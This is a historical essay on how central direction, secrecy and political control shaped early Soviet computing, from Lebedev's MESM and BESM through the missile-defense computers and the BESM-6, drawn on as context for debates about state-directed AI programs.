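# What Soviet computing teaches about state-directed AI programs

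## Central direction, secrecy and political control in Soviet technology

The Soviet Union began building electronic computers in the late 1940s, soon after Britain and the United States, and its engineers stayed close behind for some years. When a Moscow institute tested Sergei Lebedev's BESM computer in 1952, it could do only about 1,000 operations a second because parts were short. With the right parts it reached 7,000 to 8,000, and when Lebedev presented it at a conference in West Germany in 1955, foreign specialists apparently ranked it among the most powerful computers built in continental Europe. Twenty years after the first tests, the Soviet government was putting much of its effort into the Unified System, a family of computers that duplicated the functions of IBM's System/360. Lebedev had argued unsuccessfully for a Soviet design. A profile of him in Communications of the ACM covers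 both the BESM and the Unified System.

A lack of trained people does not explain the reversal. By 1991 no other country had so many scientists, and perhaps one in every two engineers on earth was Soviet, Seth Center and Emma Bates report in CSIS's *Tech-Politik*, a brief that they wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington after seminars with five historians. Nor was the trouble peculiar to computers. In October 1978 the director of the CIA invited guests to a dinner to discuss it. The subject, according to the invitation, the CIA's *DCI Discussion/Dinner on Soviet Science and Technology Lags* (1978), was a paradox: the Soviet Union spent massively on science and technology and still lagged behind the United States in nearly every field, though it did relatively better in military work than in civilian. (A lag here is the time between the leader's reaching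 a level and the follower's reaching it.)

### Three ways a state can steer

Most explanations start from the Soviet state, which owned the laboratories and factories. The state affected technology in several ways, which writers often fail to distinguish.

Central direction means that a state authority, not competing developers, chooses the goals, designs and resources of a technical program. Secrecy means rules that keep technical knowledge from other researchers, users or the public. Political control means that officials make decisions about ideas, people or projects based on loyalty, ideology or rank instead of technical merit. The Soviet Union had all three for most of its history, but one sometimes occurred without another.

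The Academy of Sciences, the state's network of institutes for fundamental research, was centrally directed but had little secrecy. Kassel (1974), in *The Relationship Between Science and the Military in the Soviet Union*, examined ten Academy projects whose exact American equivalents the US Department of Defense carried out or paid for. He saw no need to assume that secret military laboratories were duplicating this research. Soviet officials wanted to publish it because publication brought international prestige and got their scientists into meetings where they could pick up useful information.

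Secrecy could also cover work that no planner had assigned. *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1982), a study for the American research institute RAND, describes civilian scientists whose consulting for the military was largely a personal arrangement. The client might remove the context from a problem and have the scientist send the results to a postbox number, so the scientist never learned which institution had asked for them.

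The Soviet state could publicly condemn an idea while continuing related technical work. In the early 1950s Soviet journalists denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and libraries withdrew the field's founding book, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* reports that the state was secretly pursuing military computing during the same period. Geneticists fared much worse. The government banned their research in 1948, and according to the CSIS account, the ban devastated the country's ability to profit from molecular biology and hybrid crops.

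If secrecy did most of the harm to Soviet computing, a centrally directed AI program could avoid that harm by publishing its results, but publishing would help much less if central direction was the main cause.

### Who could start, fund or stop a project

Communist Party leaders set the priorities. Below them, the Council of Ministers ran the government, and Gosplan, the state planning agency, turned the priorities into five-year plans that allotted materials and set output targets. The ministries did most of the work. Each owned and ran the factories and design institutes of one industry, somewhat as a very large company might. Alexander counts nine that made weapons or their components, and reports that Russians often said hostile countries found it easier to negotiate than two ministries did. Around 1980, the Ministry of Radio Industry was responsible for computers and the Ministry of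 Electronics Industry for the integrated circuits inside them, so a computer designer depended on a ministry that did not answer to his own.

A new technology might begin in one of the Academy's 200 or so institutes, then pass to a ministry's research institute, a design bureau and finally a factory. At each step, the people working on it had different superiors and different rewards. Soviet leaders knew this was a problem. In *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981), Thane Gustafson lists five experiments they had tried over the preceding decade to fix it, including corporations that combined research and development and a larger role for the Academy in pilot production. Politics had helped create the divisions between institutions. According to CSIS, the government kept the Academy apart from the teaching universities so that scientists of doubtful loyalty could work for the state without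 influencing students.

Two bodies with very unequal power were supposed to coordinate the system. The State Committee for Science and Technology, set up in 1965, had formal authority over all scientific organizations but could not give orders to the ministries or the Academy. It relied on persuasion and on its share of the money for problems that crossed industries. The Military-Industrial Commission could make plans for weapons projects legally binding. A lead design organization drafted a decree naming the participants, tasks, financing and timetable, and everyone named had to comply once the Commission approved it. The armed forces, as the customer, could also insist that a design bureau deliver what it had promised. Alexander thinks this may have mattered more than any other device for getting results out of the planned economy.

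Every significant Soviet enterprise had a "first department" that handled classified papers under the supervision of the security police. In *Secrecy and State Capacity* (2017), the economic historian Mark Harrison, who has studied the system from the opened archives, writes that nobody in it had a right to know anything; superiors granted access case by case, and only for a time. At least a third of the paperwork that the KGB, the security police, archived in Soviet Lithuania between 1954 and 1982 kept track of other secret paperwork, though Harrison warns that one KGB archive may not be typical. In *Secret Leviathan*, he argues that more secrecy made the regime safer, but that beyond a certain point it reduced the state's capacity to get things done.

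Despite this apparatus, projects often began with one determined scientist. *Soviet Energy Technologies* describes Soviet research planning as a mixture of direction from above and initiative from below, and early computing relied largely on initiative from below. Lebedev had to persuade the government, the Academy and the Party to support his first machine. It probably helped that he could say the Americans were building one. A scientist who won such support could become the director of a large institute, and a director of Lebedev's standing chose the main line of work, found the money and acted as chief executive.

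Research money came from the state budget or, increasingly after the late 1960s, from contracts. By 1975 contracts paid for about 12 percent of the Academy's work and roughly 38 percent of its Ukrainian counterpart's. CSIS notes that a scientist who won over a central funding body or a well-connected patron could continue unpopular and risky research for a long time.

Whoever controlled the parts for a project could stop it by withholding them, so formal cancellation was rarely needed. The BESM was slow at first largely because the cathode-ray tubes it needed were going to the Strela, a rival computer. Lebedev, the BESM's designer, forced a direct comparison in 1954, won easily, and got his tubes. In the 1950s, then, the state still had competing designers, and one could overcome a rival's administrative advantage by winning a technical test. The decision to copy IBM came from the political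 leaders of the Soviet Union and its East European allies, who had concluded that their own institutions could not deliver the computing they needed. They went ahead despite designers' objections, although Lebedev's institute kept permission to design its own supercomputers.

### Knowledge or incentives

One explanation for why such a system would fall behind is that its planners could not know enough. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek published the classic version of this argument before the first Soviet computer existed. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) concedes that if a single mind had all the facts about resources and wants, finding their best use would be a matter of pure logic, but he argues that no mind ever has them. Much of what an economy depends on is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, whose skill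 is going to waste, or what surplus stock could cover a missed delivery. People cannot send this knowledge to a planning office as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

Hayek therefore wants to leave decisions to the person on the spot, who can learn what he needs to know about everyone else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared.

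In his essay, Hayek argues that economic problems arise only through change, so a planner has a much easier job in a stable industry than in a fast-moving one. He also grants that for scientific knowledge a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position, though somebody must still choose the experts. Hayek's argument against central planning therefore has less force against a committee that picks a circuit design than against a ministry that must guess what thousands of users want. The timing of the Soviet decline in computing fits this distinction. According to the Communications of the ACM account, Soviet institutes met their country's needs adequately as long as defense drove the industry in both countries, and the gap with the United States opened quickly when commercial customers replaced the military as the main force behind the American industry.

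Another explanation is that people inside the system often knew what to do but had little reason to do it. In *Innovation and Dynamism*, the Hungarian economist János Kornai argues that capitalism produced every revolutionary new civilian product, while socialism produced new military products at most. He sees the strong incentive to innovate as capitalism's main virtue. Soviet factory managers were rewarded for meeting output targets, so they had little incentive to interrupt production for something new. Weapons designers also had little incentive to try new things. Alexander explains that they could not count on contracts or plans to guarantee deliveries, so they avoided unfamiliar suppliers and untried components. When American specialists examined the Soviet SA-6 missile, they found an "unbelievably simple but effective" engine and parts identical to those in other Soviet missiles deployed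 over a span of more than ten years. There were exceptions, such as the T-64 tank of the late 1960s, in which nearly every subsystem was new.

Bad incentives could also produce too much of the wrong kind of novelty. Harrison's *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure* examines Soviet attempts in the 1930s to power aircraft with steam turbines. Research teams competed for state money, and the officials who funded them had to rely on biased information about what each team could do. Officials often kept funding projects they had already spent money on, with an occasional crackdown.

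The predictions of the two explanations depend on how far a country is from the frontier, the most advanced level of a technology anywhere in the world at a given time. For a planner of the kind Hayek criticizes, catching up to a level that others have already shown to be possible is easier than extending the frontier. When a country is catching up, markets elsewhere have already revealed which design works and what buyers want, so the planner needs only to use the result. At the frontier nobody has that knowledge yet, and an authority that picks one design never learns what it would have learned from the others. Hayek did not put the matter in these terms, but the economist Carl Benedikt Frey does in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), where he argues that centralized bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technologies and decentralized systems are good at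 pioneering new ones.

The incentive explanation, like Hayek's, predicts failure at the frontier, but for a different reason. When nobody has done something before, officials cannot tell whether a project failed despite honest effort or because people did not try. The incentive explanation is also more pessimistic than Hayek's about catching up with foreign technology. Officials can compare a copy with the foreign original, but a factory that gains nothing from quality can still produce a bad copy.

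So the Soviet failure to extend the technological frontier cannot show whether planners' ignorance or poor incentives were the main problem. Copied designs and projects with a demanding customer are more useful evidence. Copying should have gone well if ignorance was the main problem, and projects with a demanding customer should have gone better than the rest if incentives were. The better military record is only weak evidence for incentives, because the armed forces were also a single customer that knew what it wanted, which is the situation in which Hayek's planner has the least to find out.

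Chulkov (2014), in *Innovation in centralized organizations*, offers a third possibility, which does not require planners to be ignorant or managers to be lazy. He applies a model of how organizations screen new ideas. Suppose three officials judge a proposal independently, and each recognizes a good one with probability *p*. In a hierarchy all three must approve, so a good proposal survives with probability *p*³. In a "polyarchy" any one of them can fund it, so the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. For illustration, suppose *p* is 0.95 for a copy of a proven machine. The hierarchy then passes a tolerable 86 percent of good proposals. If *p* is 0.5 for an untried design, the hierarchy passes 12.5 percent and the polyarchy 87.5 percent. But the polyarchy also funds many more bad ideas, which a poor country may not be able to afford.

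Moving from adopting foreign technology to innovating is a problem in itself. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006), in *Distance to frontier, selection, and economic growth*, model an economy whose firms do both. Choosing able managers and firms matters more for innovation than for adoption, so it matters more as the economy nears the frontier. Subsidies and limits on competition may help a backward country for a while, but those who profit from them can bribe politicians to keep the policies in place. Acemoglu and colleagues expect that a country that cannot change its strategy will never reach the frontier. Their model describes firms rather than ministries, so it fits the Soviet case only by analogy.

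### One country, many causes

Writers now cite this history in arguments about artificial intelligence because governments are again deciding how far to direct a strategic technology and how much power to concentrate in doing so. Frey's article is one example, and Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) is another. Kiselev recalls that in 2016 the MIT professor Loren Graham told a Russian audience that their country had always been good at developing technologies and bad at commercializing them: "You want the milk without the cow." Kiselev blames weak property rights, the lack of independent courts and the concentration of power, and concludes that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation. That conclusion is too strong, because Frey's own evidence shows that the Soviet Union and China both grew rapidly for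 decades without secure private property.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the Soviet Union is a single case with many disadvantages at once. Nobody can test how its computer industry would have done with the same planners but open publication, or with the same secrecy but competing firms. It was also much poorer than the United States, a point CSIS stresses. CSIS argues that a country that could not afford to fund many lines of research had to place a few concentrated bets, and would probably have done so under other institutions too. A richer state might survive the same mistakes, which is one reason Center and Bates doubt that the Soviet case applies closely to China.

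Secrecy also weakened the evidence. Alexander warned in 1982 that outsiders' information on Soviet military research was especially incomplete, and much of what Western analysts wrote about the lag dates from before the archives opened. Comparisons within the country help a little, since only some institutes published and only some projects had powerful customers. But the Party gave military research priority for materials, skilled people and factory capacity, so even comparisons between military and civilian work involve projects with unequal access to resources.

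## The first Soviet computers and the attack on cybernetics, 1948 to 1955

Sergei Lebedev began experimenting with electronic computers in Kiev at the end of 1948, though no ministry had asked him to. He was an electrical engineer who had worked for almost twenty years on power grids, which required long calculations. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) reprints Lebedev's own chronology of the project and the minutes of a secret meeting about it. Malinovsky met Lebedev in 1950 and plainly admired him, so his remarks about Lebedev's rivals should be discounted somewhat.

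The Ukrainian Academy of Sciences gave Lebedev space in a war-damaged monastery building outside Kiev that buses could hardly reach in spring and autumn. Gerovitch (2001), drawing on Moscow archives in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, counts 12 designers and 15 technicians on his team. They built the MESM, which Lebedev had planned as a working model for a larger computer. The M in its name originally stood for "model". Karpova and Karpov, in an account of Lebedev's technical notes, explain that the Academy could not afford to build only a model after the war. The team therefore finished it as a usable machine, and the M came to stand for "small".

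The MESM solved its first test problem on November 6, 1950, eighteen months after the EDSAC in Cambridge, England, and went into regular service in December 1951. It was the first working computer in continental Europe that held its instructions in electronic memory. Its 6,000 vacuum tubes heated the room so much that workers had to remove part of the ceiling. Its first real job, calculating a table to improve artillery accuracy, took nearly 250,000 operations over two and a half hours, or about 28 a second. Lebedev told his colleagues that a multiplication took 8 to 9 milliseconds, about 50 percent longer than on ENIAC, the American machine of 1946.

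The MESM was slow, averaging about 50 operations a second, but for a while the Soviet Union had almost no other computers. Mathematicians working on nuclear weapons and missiles traveled from Moscow to use it. Between November 1952 and July 1953, one group ran three programs that took some 50 million operations, or nearly twelve days of continuous computing at that speed.

Lebedev got little help from his superiors in Kiev. The president of the Ukrainian Academy, a biologist, did not see much use for computers. At the secret meeting in January 1951, the chairman praised the machine but said that it was not the Academy's most important work and that the budget would shrink that year.

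Lebedev's sponsor, the mathematician and explosions expert Mikhail Lavrent'ev, reportedly wrote to Stalin about the value of digital computers for defense. In January 1950 the government issued a secret decree ordering two large computers. The Academy of Sciences was to build one at its Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow, and the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction was to build the other at its Special Design Bureau No. 245. At Stalin's request, the decree named the people responsible for each. Lavrent'ev became director of the Academy's institute in March and brought in Lebedev. By April 1952 Lebedev's laboratory alone had almost 150 people, compared with 60 in the whole institute when it opened in 1948.

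In September 1950 Lavrent'ev told his staff that Soviet computing was 10 to 15 years behind American computing, and that they had five years to catch up. The estimate is hard to take literally, since ENIAC was only four years old and the MESM was within weeks of its first run. As a director seeking money and effort, he had good reason to make the gap sound wide. The following summer he complained to the Party's Central Committee that a Soviet newspaper article would make foreign experts think the country was ten years behind.

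The number of machines is probably a better measure of the gap. In 1952 Lebedev and Mstislav Keldysh, whose mathematicians did the calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles, reported in secret that the Soviet Union had three large digital computers under construction. The Americans had 11 in operation and were building 10 more. Soviet engineers built a working computer soon after the leading countries did, but the Soviet Union was much slower to produce computers in quantity.

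### The BESM and the Strela

Serial production would go to whichever of the two teams named in the decree finished first. The ministry had a large advantage because it controlled the supply of parts. Both designs stored numbers as spots of charge on the screens of cathode-ray tubes. Because the ministry kept these tubes for its own Strela, Lebedev's group had to give the BESM a memory of mercury-filled pipes, each nearly a meter long, in which numbers circulated as pulses of sound. The arithmetic unit had to wait for the right pulse to come around, so the machine ran far below its design speed.

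When a state commission reviewed both projects in April 1951, the Strela's chief designer, Yuri Bazilevsky, argued that the country did not need the faster BESM. He said the Strela could solve all the mathematical problems in the Soviet Union within four months. Lebedev replied that the Strela was so slow that it would not finish a problem in the time between two errors. Four years later the Academy's new computing center ran one machine of each type around the clock and could not keep up with demand. The head of the Soviet government, Nikolai Bulganin, reportedly approved the weekly list of users himself. Bazilevsky's forecast was self-serving, but an honest planner might have made the same mistake, since few people in 1951 could have guessed how much computing others would want. The mistake did little harm because the government had ordered both machines.

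The figures below come mostly from Malinovsky, the Russian Virtual Computer Museum and Inventing Europe's *Computer secrets leaked via the... radio?*. Accounts differ on how much the mercury memory slowed the BESM.

| | BESM | Strela |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Academy of Sciences | Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction |
| Operations per second in 1953 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2,000 |
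| Operations per second with cathode-ray memory | about 8,000, with a peak of 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Vacuum tubes | about 5,000 | 6,200 |
| Binary digits per number | 39 | 43 |
| Machines built | 1 | 7 |

The state accepted both computers in 1953, but only the Strela went into production. Its designers won state prizes, and Bazilevsky became a Hero of Socialist Labor. Lebedev got his tubes only around the end of 1954, after the BESM had won the comparison with the Strela. A modified version, the BESM-2, went into production in 1958.

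*Strela-1, the First Soviet computer* (2006), a study that draws on declassified archives, calls the Strela "a political success but a technological failure". The table supports the second judgment, since the Strela used more tubes than the BESM and ran at a quarter of its speed. But the ministry delivered seven machines, which could together perform 14,000 operations a second, while the Academy had a single BESM. The seven went to the institutes that needed them most urgently, including those working on atomic weapons. An American visitor, the research director of the Bendix Aviation Corporation, described the Strela as "very good, fast", according to Inventing Europe.

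The ministry also used secrecy against its rival. Lebedev had explained the MESM in detail to Bazilevsky, but when Lebedev visited the ministry's bureau in return, the staff showed him a Strela already packed in boxes. In 1955 an engineer at the Academy's institute complained that he and his colleagues knew more about foreign research than about the bureau's.

In July 1954 the Academy declassified the existence of the BESM and asked the Party for permission to announce it. Party officials consulted the ministry, which objected, and they postponed the announcement. Dmitrii Panov, the institute's deputy director, then wrote a classified report arguing that hiding the existence of Soviet computers was almost like claiming that "we do not have railroads or electricity". The first announcement came in October 1955, when Lebedev presented the BESM at a conference in West Germany. The Soviet press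 got the news later.

Gerovitch concludes that rivalry between agencies, like fear of foreign spies, could lead to secrecy. The ministry could easily impose it because the Party consulted the ministry on whether secrecy was necessary. Secrecy also affected teaching. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed a university department of computing machines, submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, which used only published sources. Two years later the censors were still holding it back, and the ministry agreed to its publication only as a classified book.

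### Two orders for scientists

Computer designers also had to cope with an ideological campaign. Soviet scientists were under two orders, which Gerovitch sums up as "overtake and surpass" and "criticize and destroy". In February 1946 Stalin told them to surpass foreign science in the near future. Three years later the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, instructed contributors to the new Soviet encyclopedia to criticize "bourgeois" trends in science and technology. A scientist who borrowed from the West to catch up risked a charge of "kowtowing" to it, while one who ignored Western work could seem to be holding Soviet science back on purpose.

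The press campaign against cybernetics followed the second order. According to Nautilus, a Time magazine cover of January 1950 set it off, showing an American computer and the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" In May Boris Agapov, the science editor of a Moscow literary newspaper, mocked the capitalists' "sweet dream" of replacing workers and soldiers with obedient robots. He seems to have known of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* only from the magazine. Other writers took his article as a signal from the authorities. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii, who had not read Wiener either, took most of his arguments from Agapov. The critics called cybernetics "idealistic" because it treated information as something other than matter, and "mechanistic" because it compared the brain to a machine.

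The critics objected to comparisons between people and machines in biology and the social sciences, but not to using a computer to automate a factory or solve an equation. One of them called the invention of the computer a "real scientific and technical achievement". Computer specialists took advantage of this by presenting the computer as a giant calculator. They kept the technical content of Western work, which they treated as neutral, and left its philosophical claims for the ideologists to attack.

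Soviet computer specialists defended their work partly by renaming its concepts. "Memory" became "storage" and "information" became "data". At the secret meeting in Kiev, the chairman advised Lebedev's group to stop saying "logic operation", on the grounds that a machine could not perform one. A Russian edition of Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, appeared as "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission", with a preface denouncing cybernetics. Lebedev and Keldysh called comparisons between a computer and the brain "totally absurd" in their 1952 report, even though the report was secret.

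This protected the machines and the engineers' access to foreign knowledge. Translators used the preface to condemn an author's errors and cut the offending passages. Most Western technical books on computing appeared in Russian within two years. A translated Western survey, published in a journal of rocket technology, was the basic text for the first programming course at Moscow State University.

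But specialists who had called the computer a calculator could not easily propose it for anything else. They played down its use for processing economic data, analyzing society or doing research in biology. *Cybernetics* did not appear in Russian until 1958, ten years after the original. One of the few English copies reached the Moscow laboratory of Isaak Bruk, where a team of nine had built a small computer, the M-1, almost as a hobby. Some of Bruk's engineers began to think about wider uses. At a discussion in 1954, Nikolai Matiukhin, who had led the construction of the M-1, pointed to American business computing and said that a socialist country had even more reason to use computers because it planned its economy. By the end of 1957 he was working on air defense. Soviet attempts to apply computers to economic planning began only in the late 1950s.

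The campaign was only part of the reason for this delay. In 1955 a commission recommended that at least 20 percent of the time on the Academy's two large computers go to unclassified science, but its members, all leading defense researchers, largely ignored their own recommendation. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked on the BESM in the mid-1950s, remembered that the bomb designers had it by day and the rocket designers by night, while theoretical astronomy got "maybe five minutes". Gerovitch thinks that secrecy and security clearances kept civilians away more effectively than ideology or the shortage of machine time did. Even if economists had been free to praise Wiener in 1953, they would have had no computer to use. The campaign probably did more harm by delaying the ideas and training that civilians would need once they got access to computers.

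### The atomic bomb as a comparison

The Soviet atomic project, which ran in the same years under the same leaders, reached its goal. It had a much clearer target than the computer builders did. The Americans had shown in 1945 that a bomb was possible, and nobody could mistake a successful test for a failure. A computer could always be faster, and its most valuable uses were still unknown. Business customers in the United States soon discovered many of them.

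The bomb project also had far more resources. A committee that included members of the Politburo supervised it and could take materials and workers from any part of the economy. Finance Ministry officials complained in vain that they could not control the spending. At the end of 1948 the agency in charge employed 55,000 people, not counting construction workers, and had research contracts with more than 100 institutions.

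Soviet spies supplied designs from the American atomic bomb project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based largely on the work of historians, puts the total at about 10,000 pages. The most important spies were Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists working on the American project. Soviet intelligence received the design of the plutonium bomb twice, from different people, which reassured the Soviet project's leaders that it was not a trick. They had reason to believe that Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed. Stalin had chosen to copy the American route because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. The US government also helped by publishing an official account of its project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945. The report left out important details, but Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems and a primer for thousands of new engineers.

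The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved it two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he agrees that it "saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reasonably argues that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and so sides with Holloway, but it treats his figure as an informed guess. Holloway stresses that Soviet physicists could use the stolen material only because they were already so advanced.

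Soviet spies also gathered material on computing. One former intelligence officer recalled collecting more than 20,000 classified pages from American electronics and aircraft companies between 1942 and 1946, some of them on computers. How much of this reached Lebedev is unknown. In 1951 he told his colleagues that he had data on 18 American machines, but that it read like advertising and did not explain how the machines were built. None of his computers was a close copy of a foreign one.

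Holloway calls the closed weapons laboratories "islands of intellectual autonomy", where officials relaxed political control and scientists could argue freely. Loren Graham thinks money mattered more than freedom. The bomb project had both money and freedom, as well as a design to copy and a customer everyone was afraid to disappoint, so it is impossible to tell from its success whether knowledge or incentives mattered more.

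### Who was safe from the ideologists

Physics also came close to a purge. Rivals at Moscow University attacked the Academy's physicists over quantum mechanics and relativity, and in 1949 the Academy's side reportedly stopped the attack by pointing out that nuclear weapons depended on both theories. The geneticists, who had lost their field the year before, had no such argument. The historian Nikolai Krementsov thinks that if the Cold War had been a contest in biological weapons, the geneticists would probably have survived and the physicists might have been purged instead. Alexei Kojevnikov, another historian, gives more credit to the physicists' skill, or luck, in political maneuvering. Nobody can test either claim, but the history of computing fits Krementsov's better, because the ideologists spared calculation, which the military needed, and attacked the comparisons with brains and societies,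 which it did not need.

Military need could protect individuals as well. Bashir Rameev's institute had expelled him in his second year because his father was an "enemy of the people". He heard about ENIAC by listening illegally to the BBC. By age 32 he was deputy to the chief designer of the Strela.

Gerovitch warns against treating these pressures as uniquely Soviet. American scientists also faced loyalty checks and harsh security rules and depended on military money, though the pressure on them was usually milder.

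Cybernetics recovered only when people with military standing defended it. Stalin died in March 1953, and in August 1955 a leading philosophy journal that had published some of the fiercest attacks on cybernetics printed a long defense of it. The Party officially embraced the subject only some years later. According to Nautilus, the three authors were senior figures in military computing who had read Wiener in the classified sections of military libraries. They argued that cybernetics worked and must therefore be ideologically correct, rather than trying to reconcile it with Marxist philosophy.

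## Missile-defense computers and the cost of secrecy, 1955 to 1968

A missile-defense computer has only minutes to take in radar signals, work out an incoming warhead's path and steer an interceptor toward it, whereas a computer that calculates the effects of a bomb can run for days. Soviet engineers took on this problem in the 1950s, and by 1961 they had solved it well enough to destroy a warhead in flight.

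Work on missile defense began in August 1953, after a group of military leaders appealed to the Soviet leadership, according to the Russian news agency report *40 Years Back a Soviet Antimissile Made First-Ever Ballistic Interception* (Nikolayev, 2001). The government made Grigorii Kisunko, then 35, the lead designer. Some experts laughed at the idea of hitting one missile with another.

Lebedev's institute had a head start on the computing because it had built two special machines, Diana-1 and Diana-2, between 1952 and 1955. They read radar signals and passed them to a computer, and in an experiment the equipment tracked several aircraft at once. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum reports that the engineer Vsevolod Burtsev submitted this work for the lower of the two Soviet research degrees and the scientific council gave him the higher one.

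Kisunko nevertheless thought, when he saw the BESM, that such a "home made" machine would never go into mass production. He ordered a computer based on the Strela from the institute's rival, the ministry's design bureau, and gave Lebedev's institute a similar contract only as a backup. The builders of the test range set aside half of a large hall for each machine. Malinovsky writes that Lebedev's computer, the M-40, quickly took shape in one half, while the bureau's half stayed empty.

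### The M-40 and the test of March 1961

The M-40 used vacuum tubes and did up to 40,000 operations a second, about five times as many as the BESM. It also had to exchange data with external equipment while it calculated, which no earlier Soviet computer could do. A separate exchange processor moved data in and out while the arithmetic continued, and an interrupt system let urgent signals break into the running program. The machine could take data from six directions, with each source sending at its own pace. Two-way radio links connected it to distant installations across the range. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *M-40 Computer* gives 1956 as the date of completion, while Malinovsky says the machine started work in 1958.

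The range lay in the desert west of Lake Balkhash, in Kazakhstan. The first workers arrived in 1956 and lived in dugouts, short of water, while building railroads, highways and power lines simultaneously. In June 1957, experimental radars there detected and tracked warheads for the first time (Barskiy and Revich, 2023).

On March 4, 1961, a crew fired an R-12 ballistic missile at the range with a 500-kilogram steel plate in place of its nuclear warhead. The radar picked it up 1,500 kilometers away. The computer used the radar's data to calculate the missile's path and keep correcting it, direct the precision radars and guide the interceptor. According to Air Power Australia, the interceptor carried 16,000 tungsten carbide balls packed in explosive. On command, it threw them in a disc across the warhead's path. Film of the test confirmed the next day that the balls had destroyed the warhead.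 No country had destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead this way before.

An interceptor without a live warhead had already made a successful approach in November 1960, and the test series included 11 successes. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of failures, and a single test missile is far easier to intercept than a surprise attack by many missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, by then the Soviet leader, nevertheless told journalists that Soviet missiles could hit a fly in space.

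The missile-defense computers are the best case for state direction in the history of Soviet computing. The state chose the goal, put thousands of people to work on it and gave it the usual military priority in supplies. Kisunko needed the computer for his own missile-defense system, so he knew what it had to do and could tell whether it worked. As with the atomic bomb, success was unmistakable. But no other country had already shown that a working interceptor was possible, as the United States had with the bomb, so the case counts against the view that a directed program can only catch up.

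A demanding customer and priority in supplies were not enough, though. The ministry's bureau had the same customer, the same goal and a better position in the supply system, yet it delivered nothing to the range. Kisunko had backed the wrong designer, and the project succeeded because he had also paid for a second one. The goal was set centrally, but designers competed over how to meet it. It is hard to say how often Soviet customers could afford two designers. Missile defense was one of the state's highest priorities, and a factory that wanted a payroll computer could not have ordered two.

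Political control did some harm even here. According to Malinovsky, the project ran into early trouble because some Party officials overseeing it remembered that Kisunko's father was a kulak, one of the better-off peasants whom Stalin's government had dispossessed. Kisunko kept his post, as Rameev had on the Strela.

Lebedev's institute followed the M-40 with the M-50, which used floating-point arithmetic, a way of storing numbers that spares programmers from scaling each one by hand. Semiconductor machines later replaced the tube computers on the range. One of them, which Malinovsky calls the first Soviet computer with integrated circuits, had three processors and did 1.5 to 2 million operations a second. Between 1957 and 1962, Mikhail Kartsev, another Moscow designer, developed a transistor computer, the M-4, for a different radar. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *M-4,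 M4M, M4-2M and M4-3M Control Computers*, it was the first Soviet control computer built to order, so its engineers could estimate the calculations the radar would need and design the machine to fit them.

### The BESM-6

Military money made Lebedev's institute much better off and sped up its work on general-purpose computers. The best of these was the BESM-6, which Soviet scientists used openly for two decades.

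Some of the preparation for the BESM-6 happened outside any state plan. In 1964 the institute had a small group of young engineers and technicians build prototypes from semiconductor parts as practice. They proposed building a complete computer that kept the structure of an older tube machine but used semiconductor parts. Lebedev did not think much of a design that only exchanged one kind of part for another, but he let them go ahead. The BESM-4 was small, cheap and popular. Users at the Academy's computing center complained that it never broke down, which left young engineers with nothing to repair and demoralized them.

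For the BESM-6, Lebedev and two former students, Vladimir Melnikov and Lev Korolev, studied everything they could find in print about fast computers. The machine contained 60,000 transistors and 180,000 diodes, and it averaged up to a million operations a second, more than a hundred times the speed of the original BESM. Much of this speed came from the way they organized the work:

- The processor handled several instructions at once, each at a different stage, as cars move along an assembly line. Lebedev called this "plumbing", and engineers now call it a pipeline.
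- A small set of very fast registers kept numbers that the program was likely to need again, which saved trips to the slower main memory.
- The designers split the main memory into modules that could work at the same time.
- The hardware translated the addresses in a program into physical places in memory, so several programs could share the machine without overwriting one another.

The American CDC 6600, a common Western supercomputer of those years, was about twice as fast as the Soviet machine. This was a small gap given that Soviet components were worse, and the designers closed part of it through the machine's organization.

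Lebedev was also the first in the Soviet Union to see how much a computer depended on mathematicians and engineers working together, in Malinovsky's judgment. The BESM-6 was the first Soviet computer that a state commission accepted with a complete set of software. After that its users carried on. Hundreds of identical machines made it worthwhile to write programs that others could run, and programmers produced several operating systems, including one for the nuclear weapons program, along with compilers for Fortran, ALGOL and Pascal. (A compiler translates a program from a language that people can read into the machine's own instructions.)

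Malinovsky reports that a BESM-6 and other Soviet computers finished processing data from the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight of 1975 half an hour before the Americans did.

The institute tested a prototype in 1965. The factory had worked with the designers from early on, so it needed almost no time to prepare for production. It began production in 1968 and had built 355 machines when it stopped in 1987. The long run reflects well on the design, but it also means the factory was still making a mid-1960s computer when American students had personal computers.

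### Secrecy in daily work

Lebedev's work on missile defense became public in August 1990, sixteen years after his death, when Kisunko described it in a newspaper. By then a large part of Soviet computing had been secret for more than thirty years.

Secrecy restricted people mostly through routine procedures. The KGB decided what level of secret documents, if any, each state employee could see. It considered qualifications, family background and political loyalty, and a refusal could end a career, so officials could use clearance for political control as well as to protect secrets. *The Materiality of Secrets*, a study of everyday secrecy in the postwar Soviet Union, describes a "parasitic bureaucracy" of first departments, forms, questionnaires and cards that people had to deal with in ordinary life.

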